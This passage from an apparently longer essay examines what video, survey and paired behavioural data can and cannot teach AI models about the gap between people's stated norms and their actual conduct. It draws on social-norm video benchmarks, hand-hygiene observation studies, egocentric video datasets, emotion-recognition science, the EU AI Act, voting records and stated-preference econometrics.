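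Multiple-choice questions can also fail to show how much a model would leave out when answering in its own words. Hu and colleagues included 35 open questions about what somebody needed. Claude Opus 5 answered 68.6 percent of them completely and Gemini 3.6 Flash 28.6 percent, although their overall scores for needs were similar.

Scores on open questions depend on how strict the grading is. *Human Behavior Atlas* (2025), which Hu and colleagues count at about 102,000 items, includes MimeQA. Its instructions let the grading model accept an answer "in the same ballpark" as the human one, but not a list of possible answers.

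### Whether the behaviour fits a norm

A model may assume that people in a video are behaving as they should. In another MimeQA video, surgeons use their phones during an operation and leave one inside the patient, who dies. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered that the surgeons were acting professionally. The open model InternVL2.5 correctly answered 43.7 percent of the questions that called for social judgement without the video and 33.3 percent with it. There are fewer than 100 such questions, so the drop may be chance, but the video clearly wasn't helping much. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 25.3 percent without the video to 51.7 percent with it, while people scored 80.5 percent.

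*VIDEONORMS* (Varimalla, Xu and colleagues, 2025) came closest to having models compare a rule with an act. Each model received a 15-second clip, a transcript and a written norm, and had to decide whether the person in the clip kept the norm or broke it. A typical American norm is that people shake hands when introduced at work.

The clips came from four American television shows (*Friends*, *The Big Bang Theory*, *The Office* and *Suits*) and four comparable Chinese ones. Asking people to write norms from scratch was slow and produced too much disagreement, so Varimalla and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Pro to generate a norm for each clip, along with a verdict and evidence from the words and the behaviour. Three people who had grown up in the culture then checked and corrected every proposal.

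The annotators changed 18 to 26 percent of the entries for each American show and 42 to 53 percent for each Chinese one. All three agreed on 54 percent of the American items but only 14 percent of the Chinese ones. The final test contains the 542 items on which the annotators agreed sufficiently, in some cases after two more people joined them. The people in the clips followed 63.7 percent of the American norms and 82.9 percent of the Chinese ones.

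Because most norms were kept, a model could get most answers right by always answering "kept". The researchers therefore used macro F1, which gives equal weight to kept and broken norms. They also asked the models to cite evidence for each verdict. When a verdict was correct, GPT-5 graded its evidence from 1 to 5. The first row of the table is calculated from the shares of kept norms.

| Model | F1, US | F1, China | Verbal evidence, US / China | Nonverbal evidence, US / China |
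|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "kept" | 38.9 | 45.3 | – | – |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 39.0 | 45.3 | 2.37 / 1.96 | 2.14 / 1.64 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 63.8 | 64.9 | 2.82 / 2.78 | 2.18 / 2.23 |
| InternVL3 | 57.7 | 37.5 | 3.08 / 3.26 | 2.41 / 2.63 |
| InternVL3.5 | 71.5 | 56.4 | 2.93 / 3.06 | 2.20 / 2.61 |
| Qwen2-VL | 68.5 | 61.4 | 2.99 / 2.80 | 2.15 / 2.31 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 57.4 | 43.3 | 2.83 / 3.09 | 2.10 / 2.29 |
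| VideoChat-R1 | 69.4 | 58.8 | 2.86 / 2.96 | 2.18 / 2.29 |

LLaVA-NeXT-Video's scores are almost identical to those for always answering "kept", so it probably gave that answer nearly every time. InternVL3 made the opposite mistake on the Chinese clips, where its score of 37.5 was so low that it must have treated many kept norms as broken. So some models failed to recognise good behaviour in an unfamiliar culture. In a pooled analysis of all seven models, Varimalla and colleagues found that the odds of correctly recognising a kept norm were 57 percent higher for American clips, but they found no clear difference for broken norms.

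In both cultures, every model gave weaker nonverbal evidence than verbal evidence. On the grading scale, a score of 2 or less means the model missed the relevant cues, and a 3 means it identified them but didn't explain why they mattered. Most of the nonverbal scores fall between 2 and 3, even though they cover only correct verdicts.

Varimalla and colleagues also tested InternVL3.5 with different inputs. On American clips, it scored 69.4 with the transcript alone, 55.6 with the video alone and 71.5 with both, so the dialogue was enough for most of its verdicts. On Chinese clips, it scored 42.5 with the transcript alone, 61.5 with the video alone and 56.4 with both. They suggest that the Chinese transcripts may have been less accurate, or that Chinese speakers convey more through gesture, gaze and posture, but they did not test either explanation. A larger version of the model did no better.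 All seven models tested are open and date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how well the best current models would do.

The test also covers only norms that Gemini proposed and scenes that scriptwriters invented. Characters in comedies break norms for laughs, and Varimalla and colleagues note that scripted television mostly shows people behaving as they should, particularly in China. The 82.9 percent of norms kept in the Chinese clips therefore doesn't show how often people in China keep them.

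## What recordings of people leave out

Footage of real people seems a safer guide to conduct than those television clips, in which scriptwriters decided whether the characters would keep or break a norm. It also avoids the risk that a diarist might forget what happened or tidy it up afterwards. But it shows only what people do in front of a camera, and they often know they are being filmed.

### Conduct under observation

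Hospitals have unusually good measurements of how people change their behavior when they know someone is watching, because they send observers to check whether staff disinfect their hands. Researchers call this change the Hawthorne effect.

*Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations* (Rahe, Exner and Kruse, 2026) describes a German intensive care unit where Wi-Fi dispensers logged every use of disinfectant for six weeks. On ten mornings, a student openly watched two of the rooms and noted whether staff disinfected their hands when World Health Organization rules called for it. Staff did so 70 percent of the time. During these sessions, the dispensers in those rooms logged 3.9 uses per patient per hour, compared with 2.6 at the same time on other days.

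Rahe and colleagues conclude that staff followed the rules only about 53 percent of the time when nobody was watching. This may be too high. They reduced the 70 percent figure by 24 percent, but a fall from 3.9 to 2.6 is a reduction of a third, which would give about 47 percent. Both estimates assume that patients needed the same amount of care on both kinds of day.

The effect ended as soon as the student left, so staff already knew what to do. It also seems to have depended on who was watching, since a well-known hygiene specialist had regularly recorded rates of 80 to 85 percent in the same unit. But staff used nearly the same amount of disinfectant each time, 2.91 millilitres with the student present and 2.81 without. A film of those mornings would have shown fairly accurately how nurses disinfect their hands, but it would have given a misleading picture of how often they do it.

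Hand cleaning also fell sharply in a São Paulo hospital when no observer was present. In *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance*, Casaroto, Generoso and colleagues (2022) used infrared cameras in two intensive care rooms to detect when staff touched a patient or the equipment, so they could count how often staff should have cleaned their hands as well as how often they did. Human observers recorded a compliance rate of 64.7 percent, and the electronic system recorded 70.6 percent during the same sessions. Without an observer, the system recorded 40.3 percent across 26,421 occasions. The observers were doctors in uniform with a cover story, and as far as the researchers knew, the staff never found out what the observers were checking.

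Other hospitals have found both smaller and larger effects. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* cites differences of 7 to 16 percentage points between open and secret observation in studies before 2009, and 30 to 34 points in later ones. In another study it describes, staff cleaned their hands 21 times an hour when observed and 8 times when they were not.

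Footage of people who know about the camera may still show how they usually behave. The São Paulo cameras also recorded during the unobserved periods, when staff followed the rule less than half the time. People may largely ignore a small, silent device, at least when nobody seems to act on what it records. Hand hygiene is also unusually easy to improve on demand. *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting* reports that the effect of observation depends on how many opportunities observers see, how low compliance was to begin with and how easy it is to comply. Observation should therefore have less effect on behavior people can't easily change, such as how fast they work when they are already rushing.

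The sociologist Erving Goffman described this kind of difference in *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1956), which compares social life to theatre. People are front stage when they perform for an audience, such as the guests in a hotel dining room. Back stage, where that audience can't see them, they prepare the performance and relax. In a hotel Goffman studied in Shetland, the kitchen staff reshaped used pats of butter and sent them out again as if they were fresh. If there had been a camera in the kitchen, the staff might have performed for it too.

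Goffman thought that people still perform back stage, where cooks and waiters keep up appearances in front of one another. Front-stage conduct is also real behavior. The German patients benefited from cleaner hands while the student was there, but it would be a mistake to assume that staff behave the same way when she isn't.

### Who films, and what they keep

Footage has usually passed through several people's hands before a model learns from it. For video, the *r* in the formula for reporting bias is therefore the product of three probabilities:

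*r* = *P*(filmed) × *P*(shared, if filmed) × *P*(kept in the dataset, if shared)

Much of the video that models learn from was made for an audience. Kinetics, a standard collection for teaching models to recognise actions, consists of clips from YouTube, and HowTo100M consists of instructional videos from the same site. Someone posting a video about fixing a tap will usually cut the time spent looking for the right spanner. Other collections are staged. *EgoPrivacy* (2025) describes Charades-Ego as 7,860 videos of everyday indoor activities, but the people in them were acting out short scripts.

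Robot developers have recently collected a lot of footage from cameras that people wear on their heads. The table uses figures that Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues (2026) compiled in *HubEgo-100K*, which describes one of these collections.

| Dataset | Hours | People recording | What they recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego4D | 3,670 | 931 | Daily life in nine countries |
| Ego-Exo4D | 1,286 (all cameras) | 740 | Skilled activities in 123 scenes |
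| EPIC-KITCHENS-100 | 100 | 37 | Cooking in their own kitchens |
| Assembly101 | 513 (all cameras) | 53 | Putting toys together at a laboratory desk |
| Egocentric-100K | 100,405 | Not reported | Manual labour |
| HubEgo-100K, first release | 10,124 | 12,227 | Their own work, mostly in workplaces |

HubEgo-100K is less staged than most such datasets. Its contributors, who include bricklayers, hairdressers and watchmakers, wore phones on their heads while doing their ordinary jobs, without a script. But the developers then used a model to keep only the segments in which the worker's hands were performing the named task. They estimate that workers are on task in 96.9 percent of the remaining footage, so someone who spends a quarter of the day chatting or looking at a phone would seem in the dataset to work almost without stopping.

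The developers also limited the most common tasks so that none would dominate, so the dataset doesn't show how often people do each kind of work. To protect privacy, they removed the sound, all care tasks performed on another person, and any segment in which their software detected a child or another person's face. These choices make sense for teaching a robot to lay bricks, but they remove nearly everything a model would need to learn how bricklayers treat one another.

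Home recordings show more of the other people present. In *Ego-OSCAR* (2026), people filmed themselves cooking, washing up and doing laundry. Family members and visitors appear in the videos, but software blurs their faces. *HumanCOIN* (2026), another first-person collection, also blurs faces in every video it releases. The blurring that hides people's identities also hides most of their winks, frowns and glances.

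What a recording leaves out also depends on where it is made and where the camera is. At home, people can film when it suits them and switch the camera off before an argument. At work, they may worry about what their employer will see. A fixed camera records everyone who enters the room but loses them when they leave. A body-worn camera follows its wearer and shows what their hands are doing, but almost never their face.

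The best defence of such footage is its variety. With more than 12,000 contributors, one person's performance for the camera has little effect on the whole, and even a staged video may contain unplanned behaviour in the background. A model can therefore learn much about how people move and use tools. But more contributors won't help it learn about conduct that the filters always remove, because the *r* of that conduct is zero.

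### Feelings on faces

Even complete footage would not directly show what people feel. Many emotion-recognition systems assume that a scowl means anger and a smile means happiness. In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the evidence for this assumption in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. They examined how reliably people make a particular face when they feel a particular emotion, whether people make that face only then, and whether the answers hold across cultures and situations.

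They concluded that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but not consistently enough for an observer to infer the emotion from the face alone. Research since then suggests that angry adults scowl only about a third of the time. People also scowl when concentrating, so anyone who used scowls in a recording to identify anger would miss most of it and mistake some concentration for anger.

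Actors don't stick to the standard faces either. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 categories of emotion, only fear, happiness and surprise had moderately reliable and distinctive expressions. People judged the emotions in the photographs differently when they knew the scenario.

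People who believe facial expressions are universal cite many studies of how people interpret faces. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* describes the classic study, in which members of an isolated community in Papua New Guinea showed how they would look in emotional situations, such as the death of a child. Americans recognised the emotions well, and the Papua New Guineans recognised those that Americans had posed. *Social perception inferences of computer-generated faces* cites a study that found significant agreement about six expressions across 27 countries. But *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, which used less leading methods in Tanzania, found little evidence that people everywhere see the same emotions in the same faces.

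Much of this evidence is about what people think a posed face means. To interpret recordings of real life, a model needs evidence about which faces people make when they feel something. People could all agree that a scowl means anger, as they agree that a heart means love, and still rarely scowl when they are angry.

In a 2021 study in *Nature*, Alan Cowen and colleagues used software to find 16 kinds of facial expression in six million online videos from 144 countries. Each kind tended to occur in similar situations around the world, which is good evidence that expressions are not random. However, the software had learned from people's labels of emotions, and the researchers measured the situations in the videos rather than what anyone felt. People had also chosen which videos to post, and someone who films a birthday party probably expects smiles.

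In *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference*, Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues (2019) favour an account between these positions. On this view, parts of an expression reflect quick judgements about a situation, such as whether it is new or unpleasant, and observers infer the emotion from the combination. A raised eyebrow might show that someone is surprised without showing whether they are pleased. In *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?*, Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori (2023) say the debate is still open and argue that researchers should study the whole moving body in its context. Video is more useful for this than photographs, but a close-up of a face is not enough.

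Motives are even harder to capture, because a record of an act, like a record of clicks, doesn't establish why somebody did it. A nurse who disinfects her hands while the student watches may be thinking of her patient, her reputation or nothing in particular, and the movement is the same in each case.

### Detecting lies from video

Lying is an especially hard test, because the speaker is trying to hide the mismatch between words and facts. People are bad at detecting lies. A 2006 meta-analysis by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo covered nearly 25,000 people judging whether statements were true. They were right 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They recognised 61 percent of the true statements but only 47 percent of the lies.

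Models do not clearly do better. In a 2025 study, David Markowitz and Timothy Levine had AI judges assess recorded interviews. In interviews that resembled interrogations, the judges detected about 86 percent of the lies but accepted only about 20 percent of the true statements. Because they called most statements lies, they would be right only about 53 percent of the time if lies and true statements were equally common. Newer models may well do better, but showing this would require recordings in which researchers know who lied.

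Such recordings are scarce and often artificial. *DeceptionX* (2026) lists five video datasets, all small:

| Dataset | Setting | Videos | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real Life Trials | Courtroom | 121 | 61 |
| POLLY | Public speeches | 146 | 73 |
| Bag of Lies | Laboratory | 325 | 162 |
| MU3D | Laboratory | 320 | 160 |
| Box of Lies | Game show | 1,049 | 862 |

A model that always answered "lie" would be right on 82 percent of the game-show clips. The celebrities in those clips are also bluffing for fun, and people in laboratories often lie because a researcher has asked them to. Courtroom lies have real consequences, but the labels showing who lied in the trial clips had to come largely from verdicts, and courts make mistakes.

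*DeceptionX* tries to make lie detection more transparent by training models to cite evidence and explain their verdicts. Models produced much of the training material, and people checked it. An explanation may help a user spot an obvious error, but "he looked away before answering" can sound convincing even if truthful people look away just as often. In daily life, people usually discover lies later, from a document, a confession or someone else's account, and the original video may contain none of these.

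### Private conduct and the law

People are most likely to depart from their stated norms when they expect no one to see, and that is also when they are least willing to be filmed. The *HumanCOIN* participants gave written consent and could withdraw at any time, and *Ego-OSCAR* also required permission from the owner of each space. These conditions are reasonable, but a man who shouts at his children every evening is unlikely to volunteer, and if he does, he can leave the camera off until they are in bed.

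Consent from the person wearing the camera doesn't cover everybody else in the room. Removing faces partly protects bystanders, but the wearer may still be recognisable from their voice, kitchen or way of moving. Some of what these rules keep out of datasets should stay out. Developers aren't entitled to listen to families argue just because a model that knew more about it might give better advice.

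The European Union's AI Act restricts what organisations can infer from recordings. Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers both selling and using such systems. For example, a school could not use software that rates pupils' boredom from their faces, and a call centre could not use software that monitors its staff's voices for irritation.

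The Act's recitals, which explain its articles, give two main reasons for the ban. One is the imbalance of power at work and in education, where a wrong inference could lead to unfair treatment. The other is the systems' scientific shortcomings, which Recital 44 lists as limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability. Barrett and her colleagues examined the same three problems.

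The ban has several limits:

- **Visible expressions.** According to *Recital 18*, merely detecting an obvious smile or gesture does not count as emotion recognition, but using it to infer an emotion does. Pain and fatigue don't count as emotions, so a system may check whether a pilot is tired.
- **Intentions.** The Act's definition of an emotion recognition system includes systems that infer intentions, but Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* therefore reads the ban as narrower than the definition. It is mistaken that Recital 44 doesn't mention intentions, but the recital's sentence about the ban does refer only to people's "emotional state".
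- **Research.** The Act does not apply to systems that developers build and use solely for scientific research, or to most testing before a product's release. Data protection law still applies, and tests in real-world conditions don't get the second exemption.

In guidelines that do not bind courts, the European Commission interprets the ban as covering inferences from biometric data. HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that this data includes posture, movement and typing as well as faces and voices.

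This ban has applied since February 2025, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, left it unchanged. The amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which include emotion recognition in other settings, until 2 December 2027. But since 2 August 2026, organisations have had to tell people when they use emotion recognition on them, according to the National Law Review. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that a year after the ban took effect, no authority had announced any action under it or the Act's other bans.

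Article 5(1)(f) restricts inference rather than recording. It doesn't stop an employer from filming staff or counting how often they disinfect their hands, although other laws may. It also doesn't stop a developer from training a general model on videos of faces, as long as nobody uses the model to infer how employees or pupils feel.

### Better records and their costs

Longer recordings give people time to get used to the camera and make it harder to keep up a performance. *EgoMonth* (2026) followed 20 people for 20 to 120 days each. It offers a rare look at the same person's habits over several weeks, but most of each person's life still happened off camera. Its 301 hours of clips, which average 24.5 minutes each, come to about 15 hours per person, or roughly one waking day.

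Recording everything would be expensive as well as intrusive. HubEgo-100K's video takes up 43.5 terabytes, or about 4.3 gigabytes an hour. At that rate, filming one person for 16 hours a day would produce about 25 terabytes a year, and somebody would have to blur everyone that person met or get their consent.

Hidden observers avoid the problem of habituation. In *Effect of Frequency of Changing Point-of-Use Reminder Signs*, a randomised trial, observers with a cover story stood in hospital corridors and recorded whether staff cleaned their hands on entering and leaving patients' rooms. They limited each session to 15 minutes because earlier work had found that staff began to behave better after about that long. Field experiments like this can also show what causes a change, because researchers assign the signs at random. But they require trained observers, usually cover only one kind of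 behaviour, and involve watching people who have not agreed to it. Observers in a corridor also miss what happens at the bedside.

Administrative records, such as payrolls, till receipts and door logs, are often much cheaper because organisations already keep them. They can span years and include people who would never volunteer for a study. The German dispensers produced similar records without identifying anybody. But a dispenser log shows only that somebody, possibly a visitor, pressed a lever, not whether the rules required it. Rahe and colleagues could estimate a rate only by combining the log with the student's observations.

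The São Paulo system solved that problem by also detecting the occasions when staff should have cleaned their hands. But Casaroto and colleagues had technical trouble almost half the time while validating the system, partly because staff moved the cameras, and they could not afford to equip more rooms. They also suspect that some staff disliked wearing the identification badges because they worried about being monitored.

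## What data would let a model separate words from deeds

To learn which statements to believe, a model needs paired data, which record what the same person said and did about the same matter. From even a perfect record of conduct, a model could learn only how often people do something and compare that with how often they say they do. This would show the overall size of the gap between words and deeds, but not whose words to trust.

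### Why two averages are not enough

Suppose a share *p* of the people in a town recycle every week. Of those who do, a share *a* say so in a survey. Of those who don't, a share *b* claim to do it anyway. The share of the whole town who say they recycle is then:

*s* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

A survey result of *s* = 0.8 gives one equation with three unknowns. Perhaps 80 percent of people recycle and everyone answers honestly (*p* = 0.8, *a* = 1, *b* = 0). Or perhaps only half recycle, and 60 percent of the others falsely say they do (*p* = 0.5, *a* = 1, *b* = 0.6), since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 is also 0.8. Surveying more people would measure *s* more precisely but would not show which explanation is right.

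Now suppose video of the bins shows that half the town recycles, but nobody can match the footage to the survey answers. This rules out the honest town and reveals a 30-point gap, but *a* and *b* could still take many values.

| | *a* = 1, *b* = 0.6 | *a* = *b* = 0.8 | *a* = 0.6, *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of those who say they recycle, share who do | 62.5% | 50% | 37.5% |
| Of those who say they don't, share who do | 0% | 50% | 100% |

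If *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.6, anyone who admits to not recycling is telling the truth. If both are 0.8, the answers carry no information about who recycles. The second case is far-fetched, but it fits both averages as well as the first does, so only common sense rules it out. The town council could work out how many lorries it needs without knowing which case is true, but it couldn't work out which residents to believe.

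A model trained on text and unmatched video has the same problem wherever no published study links the two. With paired data, researchers can count how many doers and how many non-doers claim the behavior, which gives *a* and *b* directly.

### Paired records of voting

American elections are a good source of data that pair words with deeds, because public records show who voted, though not for whom. *Vote Self-Prediction Hardly Predicts Who Will Vote, and Is (Misleadingly) Unbiased* (Rogers and Aida, 2013) matched these records to what people had told callers before three elections. In New Jersey in 2009, 8,798 people said they planned to vote, and 45.8 percent of them did. Another 3,149 said they did not plan to vote, and 29.3 percent of them did.

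Excluding people who were unsure, these figures give *p* = 0.41, *s* = 0.74, *a* = 0.81 and *b* = 0.68. Non-voters were almost as likely as voters to say that they would vote. Predicting that everyone would do as they said would have been right 52 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for predicting that nobody would vote. A forecaster who knew only the two averages, *p* and *s*, could have concluded only that between 20 and 56 percent of the people who said yes would vote.

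These voters were unusual in that all were Black or Hispanic and had voted in 2008 but not in 2006. The callers also said they were calling to encourage people to vote, which may have made it harder to say no. In surveys before the 2008 presidential election, 87 percent of those who said they were almost certain to vote did vote, as did more than half of the 201 people who said they would not. The values of *a* and *b* for one election are therefore a poor guide to another election, and an even poorer guide to recycling.

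Past voting predicted turnout better than what people said they would do. In New Jersey, 66 percent of people who had voted in both of the previous two general elections but said they would not vote this time did vote, compared with 40 percent of those who had voted in neither but said they would. Rogers and Aida still improved the forecast a little by combining people's statements with their voting history.

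The way people spoke also helped predict whether they would vote. In *Unacquainted callers can predict which citizens will vote* (Rogers, ten Brinke and Carney, 2016), callers rated how likely people were to follow through on what they had said. In one study of 4,463 people, self-predicted voters whom callers rated as certain to vote were twice as likely to vote as those rated unlikely to. A second study traced the callers' accuracy to nonverbal signals of uncertainty and deception. To learn from these signals, a model would need recordings, since transcripts omit them, and turnout records to show what they meant.

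### Estimating stated and actual choices together

Economists have combined data on words and deeds for decades, because each can supply information that the other lacks. Records of journeys can't show how many people would use a train that doesn't exist yet. Researchers can ask people in a survey, but people may not do what they say. Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa proposed a way to combine the two kinds of data in *Estimation of switching models from revealed preferences and stated intentions* (1990).

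Their method assumes that people choose the option with the highest utility, a number for how attractive it is to them. There is one equation for actual choices and another for stated ones:

*U*(actual) = *βx* + *αw* + *ε*

*U*(stated) = *βx* + *γz* + *ε*′

*x* represents features that affect both actual choices and survey answers, such as travel time and cost, and *β* is the weight people give them. The term *αw* covers influences on actual choices only, and *γz* covers influences on survey answers only, including bias and the appeal of services that don't exist yet. The random terms *ε* and *ε*′ cover everything else.

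Survey answers may be noisier than actual choices, so the method adds a scale parameter, *μ*:

Var(*ε*) = *μ*² Var(*ε*′)

If the survey answers are noisier, *μ* is below 1. If *V* is the utility without its random part, the probability of choosing option *i* is:

*P*(*i*) = exp(*μV*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*μV*ⱼ)

For actual choices, *μ* is fixed at 1. The researcher then finds the values that maximise the combined log-likelihood, which measures how well the equations fit both sets of data:

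log *L* = log *L*(actual; *α*, *β*) + log *L*(stated; *β*, *γ*, *μ*)

Because *β* appears in both parts, the survey helps estimate how people trade time against money. The forecast then uses the equation for actual choices, plus the survey's estimate for the new service.

In *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada applied this to a Japanese railway that ran 26 trains a day on one route. Four of the trains had more comfortable carriages and were always full, and the operator wanted to know how many passengers it would gain by upgrading more trains. The researchers asked travellers how they had travelled and how they would prefer to travel if the service changed.

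Business travellers valued an hour of their time at about 1,500 yen based on their actual choices and 400 yen based on their stated choices. The joint estimate was 560 yen, and none of these figures was precise. The scale parameter was 1.33, not significantly different from 1, so the survey answers were about as noisy as the actual choices. The model predicted that running 13 comfortable trains a day would raise rail journeys by 5.4 percent.

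The model also reproduced the current number of passengers almost exactly, but this is weak evidence for the forecast because the researchers had fitted the model to current travel. They did not report what happened after an upgrade. The method also depends on people making the same trade-offs in surveys as they do in real life. If they tell a researcher that they would pay for comfort and then buy the cheapest ticket, a shared *β* will produce misleading forecasts.

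Others have used the approach for products that few people could yet buy. *Joint Mixed Logit Models of Stated and Revealed Preferences for Alternative-fuel Vehicles* (Brownstone, Bunch and Train, 1999) combined data on Californian households' actual cars with their stated choices among electric and other alternatives. Phones can now record what people do in much more detail. For *Mobility Behaviour of Immigrants in Canada* (Alsaleh, Farooq and Patterson, 2026), an app recorded more than 80,000 trips by 100 people and also asked them about hypothetical trips, some by e-scooter or shared electric bike.

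Joint estimation can combine stated choices from some people with actual choices from others, so it can correct an average without showing whose statements are reliable. *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched* (Méango, Henry and colleagues, 2025) instead uses people's statements to sort them into types. Someone who reports a 90 percent chance of accepting a job at any wage differs from someone who reports 90 percent at a high wage and 10 percent at a low one, even if both exaggerate. Comparing what people of the same type did in different circumstances then helps isolate the effect of those circumstances.

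In 2016, an American survey asked people under 65 how likely they were to be working in two years if their health was good, and how likely if it was poor. The 2018 survey recorded their health and whether they were working. The stated chances implied that poor health would raise the probability of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. Estimates of this effect from people's actual choices were smaller, and using the statements to sort people into types barely changed those estimates.

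This method assumes that the same hidden traits influence both what people say and what they do, but not that the two agree. Méango and colleagues show that under this assumption, matched data can give a single estimate of an effect, while unmatched data, such as the New Jersey averages, generally give only a range.

### Telling a norm from a habit

Paired data can show that people do what they say, but not whether they feel obliged to. In an office where nearly everyone has coffee after lunch but nobody scolds a colleague for drinking tea, coffee may be only a habit. But if people glare at someone who leaves a dirty mug in the sink, there is probably a norm against doing so, even if half the staff do it.

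*Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) studied how people draw such conclusions. In one story, Bailey finishes a meal and leaves the tray on the table, although the restaurant has a place to return it. Casey sees this and either asks Bailey to return the tray or says nothing. The reader judges how likely it is that customers are supposed to return their trays.

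Suppose, using invented numbers, that the reader starts with even odds, 1:1, that a norm exists. Bailey would leave the tray 30 percent of the time if there were a norm and 70 percent of the time if there weren't, so seeing Bailey leave it lowers the odds to 3:7, a probability of 30 percent. Casey would object 40 percent of the time if there were a norm and 5 percent of the time otherwise, so an objection multiplies the odds by 8, to 24:7, and raises the probability to 77 percent. With these numbers, the breach and the complaint together are better evidence of a norm than if Bailey had silently returned the tray, which would have raised the probability only to 70 percent.

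Casey might simply hate untidy tables, so Tan and Ong included personal desires in their models as well as norms. Complaints from several strangers are better evidence of a norm than repeated complaints from one fussy customer, because a norm applies to everyone in the same setting while a desire belongs to one person.

They asked 200 Americans to judge this story and a similar one about littering. As in the example, a breach made participants less confident that a norm existed, and an objection made them more confident again. The model in which norms influence both desires and actions predicted their average judgements best overall, with a correlation of .94. However, a model without norms did just as well in the tray story, so only the results from the littering story clearly supported including norms.

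The experiment shows how people reason about norms in short stories, but not whether their conclusions about real places are right. People also often dislike a breach and say nothing, so their silence doesn't prove they accept it. A model learning from video would have to recognise reactions as slight as a frown, and the models that Huynh and colleagues tested on clips of children missed about half of the reactions. Text, by contrast, overrepresents objections, because people are far more likely to write down a complaint than a breach that nobody minded.

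### What conduct alone cannot settle

A complete record of someone's conduct would still not reveal what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this by dividing the explanation of a person's conduct into two parts. The reward function describes what they want, and the planner turns those wants into actions, including any mistakes and biases:

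planner(reward) = conduct

An observer sees only the right-hand side. Suppose a man smokes every evening. At least three accounts fit:

- He wants to smoke and does what he wants.
- He wants not to smoke and always does the opposite of what he wants.
- He wants nothing at all and smokes by reflex.

Watching a person for longer wouldn't help, because each account of their behavior can be extended to fit whatever they do next. For any reward function, there is a planner that produces the observed behavior regardless of that function.

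Choosing the simplest account of the man's behaviour would favour one of the crude accounts over the realistic one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both, so that the man wants the opposite and acts against his wants, hardly lengthens the program. A realistic account is longer because it has to include which biases he has and how strong they are in each situation.

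This part of the argument depends on choosing a reasonable programming language, since in a contrived one the realistic account could be the shortest. The claim that realistic accounts are complex also rests on argument rather than proof. But simplicity clearly can't distinguish an account from its reversal.

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the problem is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and often agree, so they must share assumptions about what counts as sensible behaviour. A model could start with similar assumptions, such as that people are roughly rational, and adjust them to fit what people do. It can't get these assumptions from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative because they express beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational.

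The result matters less for prediction, because all three accounts of the smoker predict the same behavior. It matters more when someone asks a model to help him get what he wants. If the smoker says he is trying to quit, saying so is also behavior, and he might be doing it to please his wife. The model can treat his statement as evidence of what he wants only if it also assumes something about when people are sincere. That assumption is modest for a private talk with a doctor, but people's accounts of their own values can change with something as trivial as question order.

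### Models tested on the same person's words and choices

Jung and An's click logs did not include what readers said they liked, so their model could not learn how stated preferences related to clicks. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used a public dataset, PRISM, that has both kinds of data for people's opinions of AI answers. PRISM's 1,396 participants rated how much they cared about seven qualities, such as accuracy, safety and creativity. They then had several conversations in which up to four language models answered the same opening message, and they scored each answer from 1 to 100.

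Length had the strongest association with these scores, although the survey had no question about it. Among answers to the same message, those one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher, controlling for their other measured features and which model wrote them.

Whether people's stated priorities matched their scores depended on how the researchers measured each quality. They first used features of the text, such as the number of cautious phrases as a sign of safety. On average, people who said they cared more about a quality did not clearly give higher scores to text with more signs of it. But they did give relatively higher scores to models that other participants had rated as strong on that quality. Many of the textual signs were poor measures of what readers perceived, so a researcher who relied on them would have found a say-do gap that was partly measurement error. The early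 attitude studies that asked about one thing and measured another had much the same problem.

People's specific requests predicted how much weight they gave to length, but their general priorities did not. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight when they scored later ones.

Knowing about the individual hardly improved predictions, though. A model based on everyone's ratings put pairs of answers in the right order 65.8 percent of the time. The most useful personal information, people's written feedback on other conversations, added 0.13 percentage points. Replacing the general model with a better one added 1.11 points. No method of adding stated priorities produced a detectable improvement.

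Chen, Zheng and Zhu did find stable differences in how people weighed length and several other features, but a typical participant had only six conversations, too few to estimate that person's preferences accurately. PRISM-X, a follow-up they describe, recruited 530 of the same people two years later and found that fine-tuning on an individual's ratings was only slightly better than fine-tuning on everyone's. In *LiteraryTaste*, another study they cite, the stated tastes of 60 readers were of limited use for predicting which pieces of creative writing they chose.

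Scoring an AI answer is very different from voting or washing one's hands. It takes a few seconds, costs nothing, and gives people little to hide. These studies show that pairing does not guarantee better predictions about individuals, but they don't show how much it would help when people have reason to misreport what they do.

### What a decisive test would look like

A decisive test would train copies of the same model on the same amount of data and vary only how the data links what people say to what they do. Voting would be a practical subject because researchers have already recorded calls and matched people to turnout records.

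| Training data | What the model could learn about the gap |
|---|---|
| Statements only | Nothing direct |
| Statements, plus overall turnout | Its average size |
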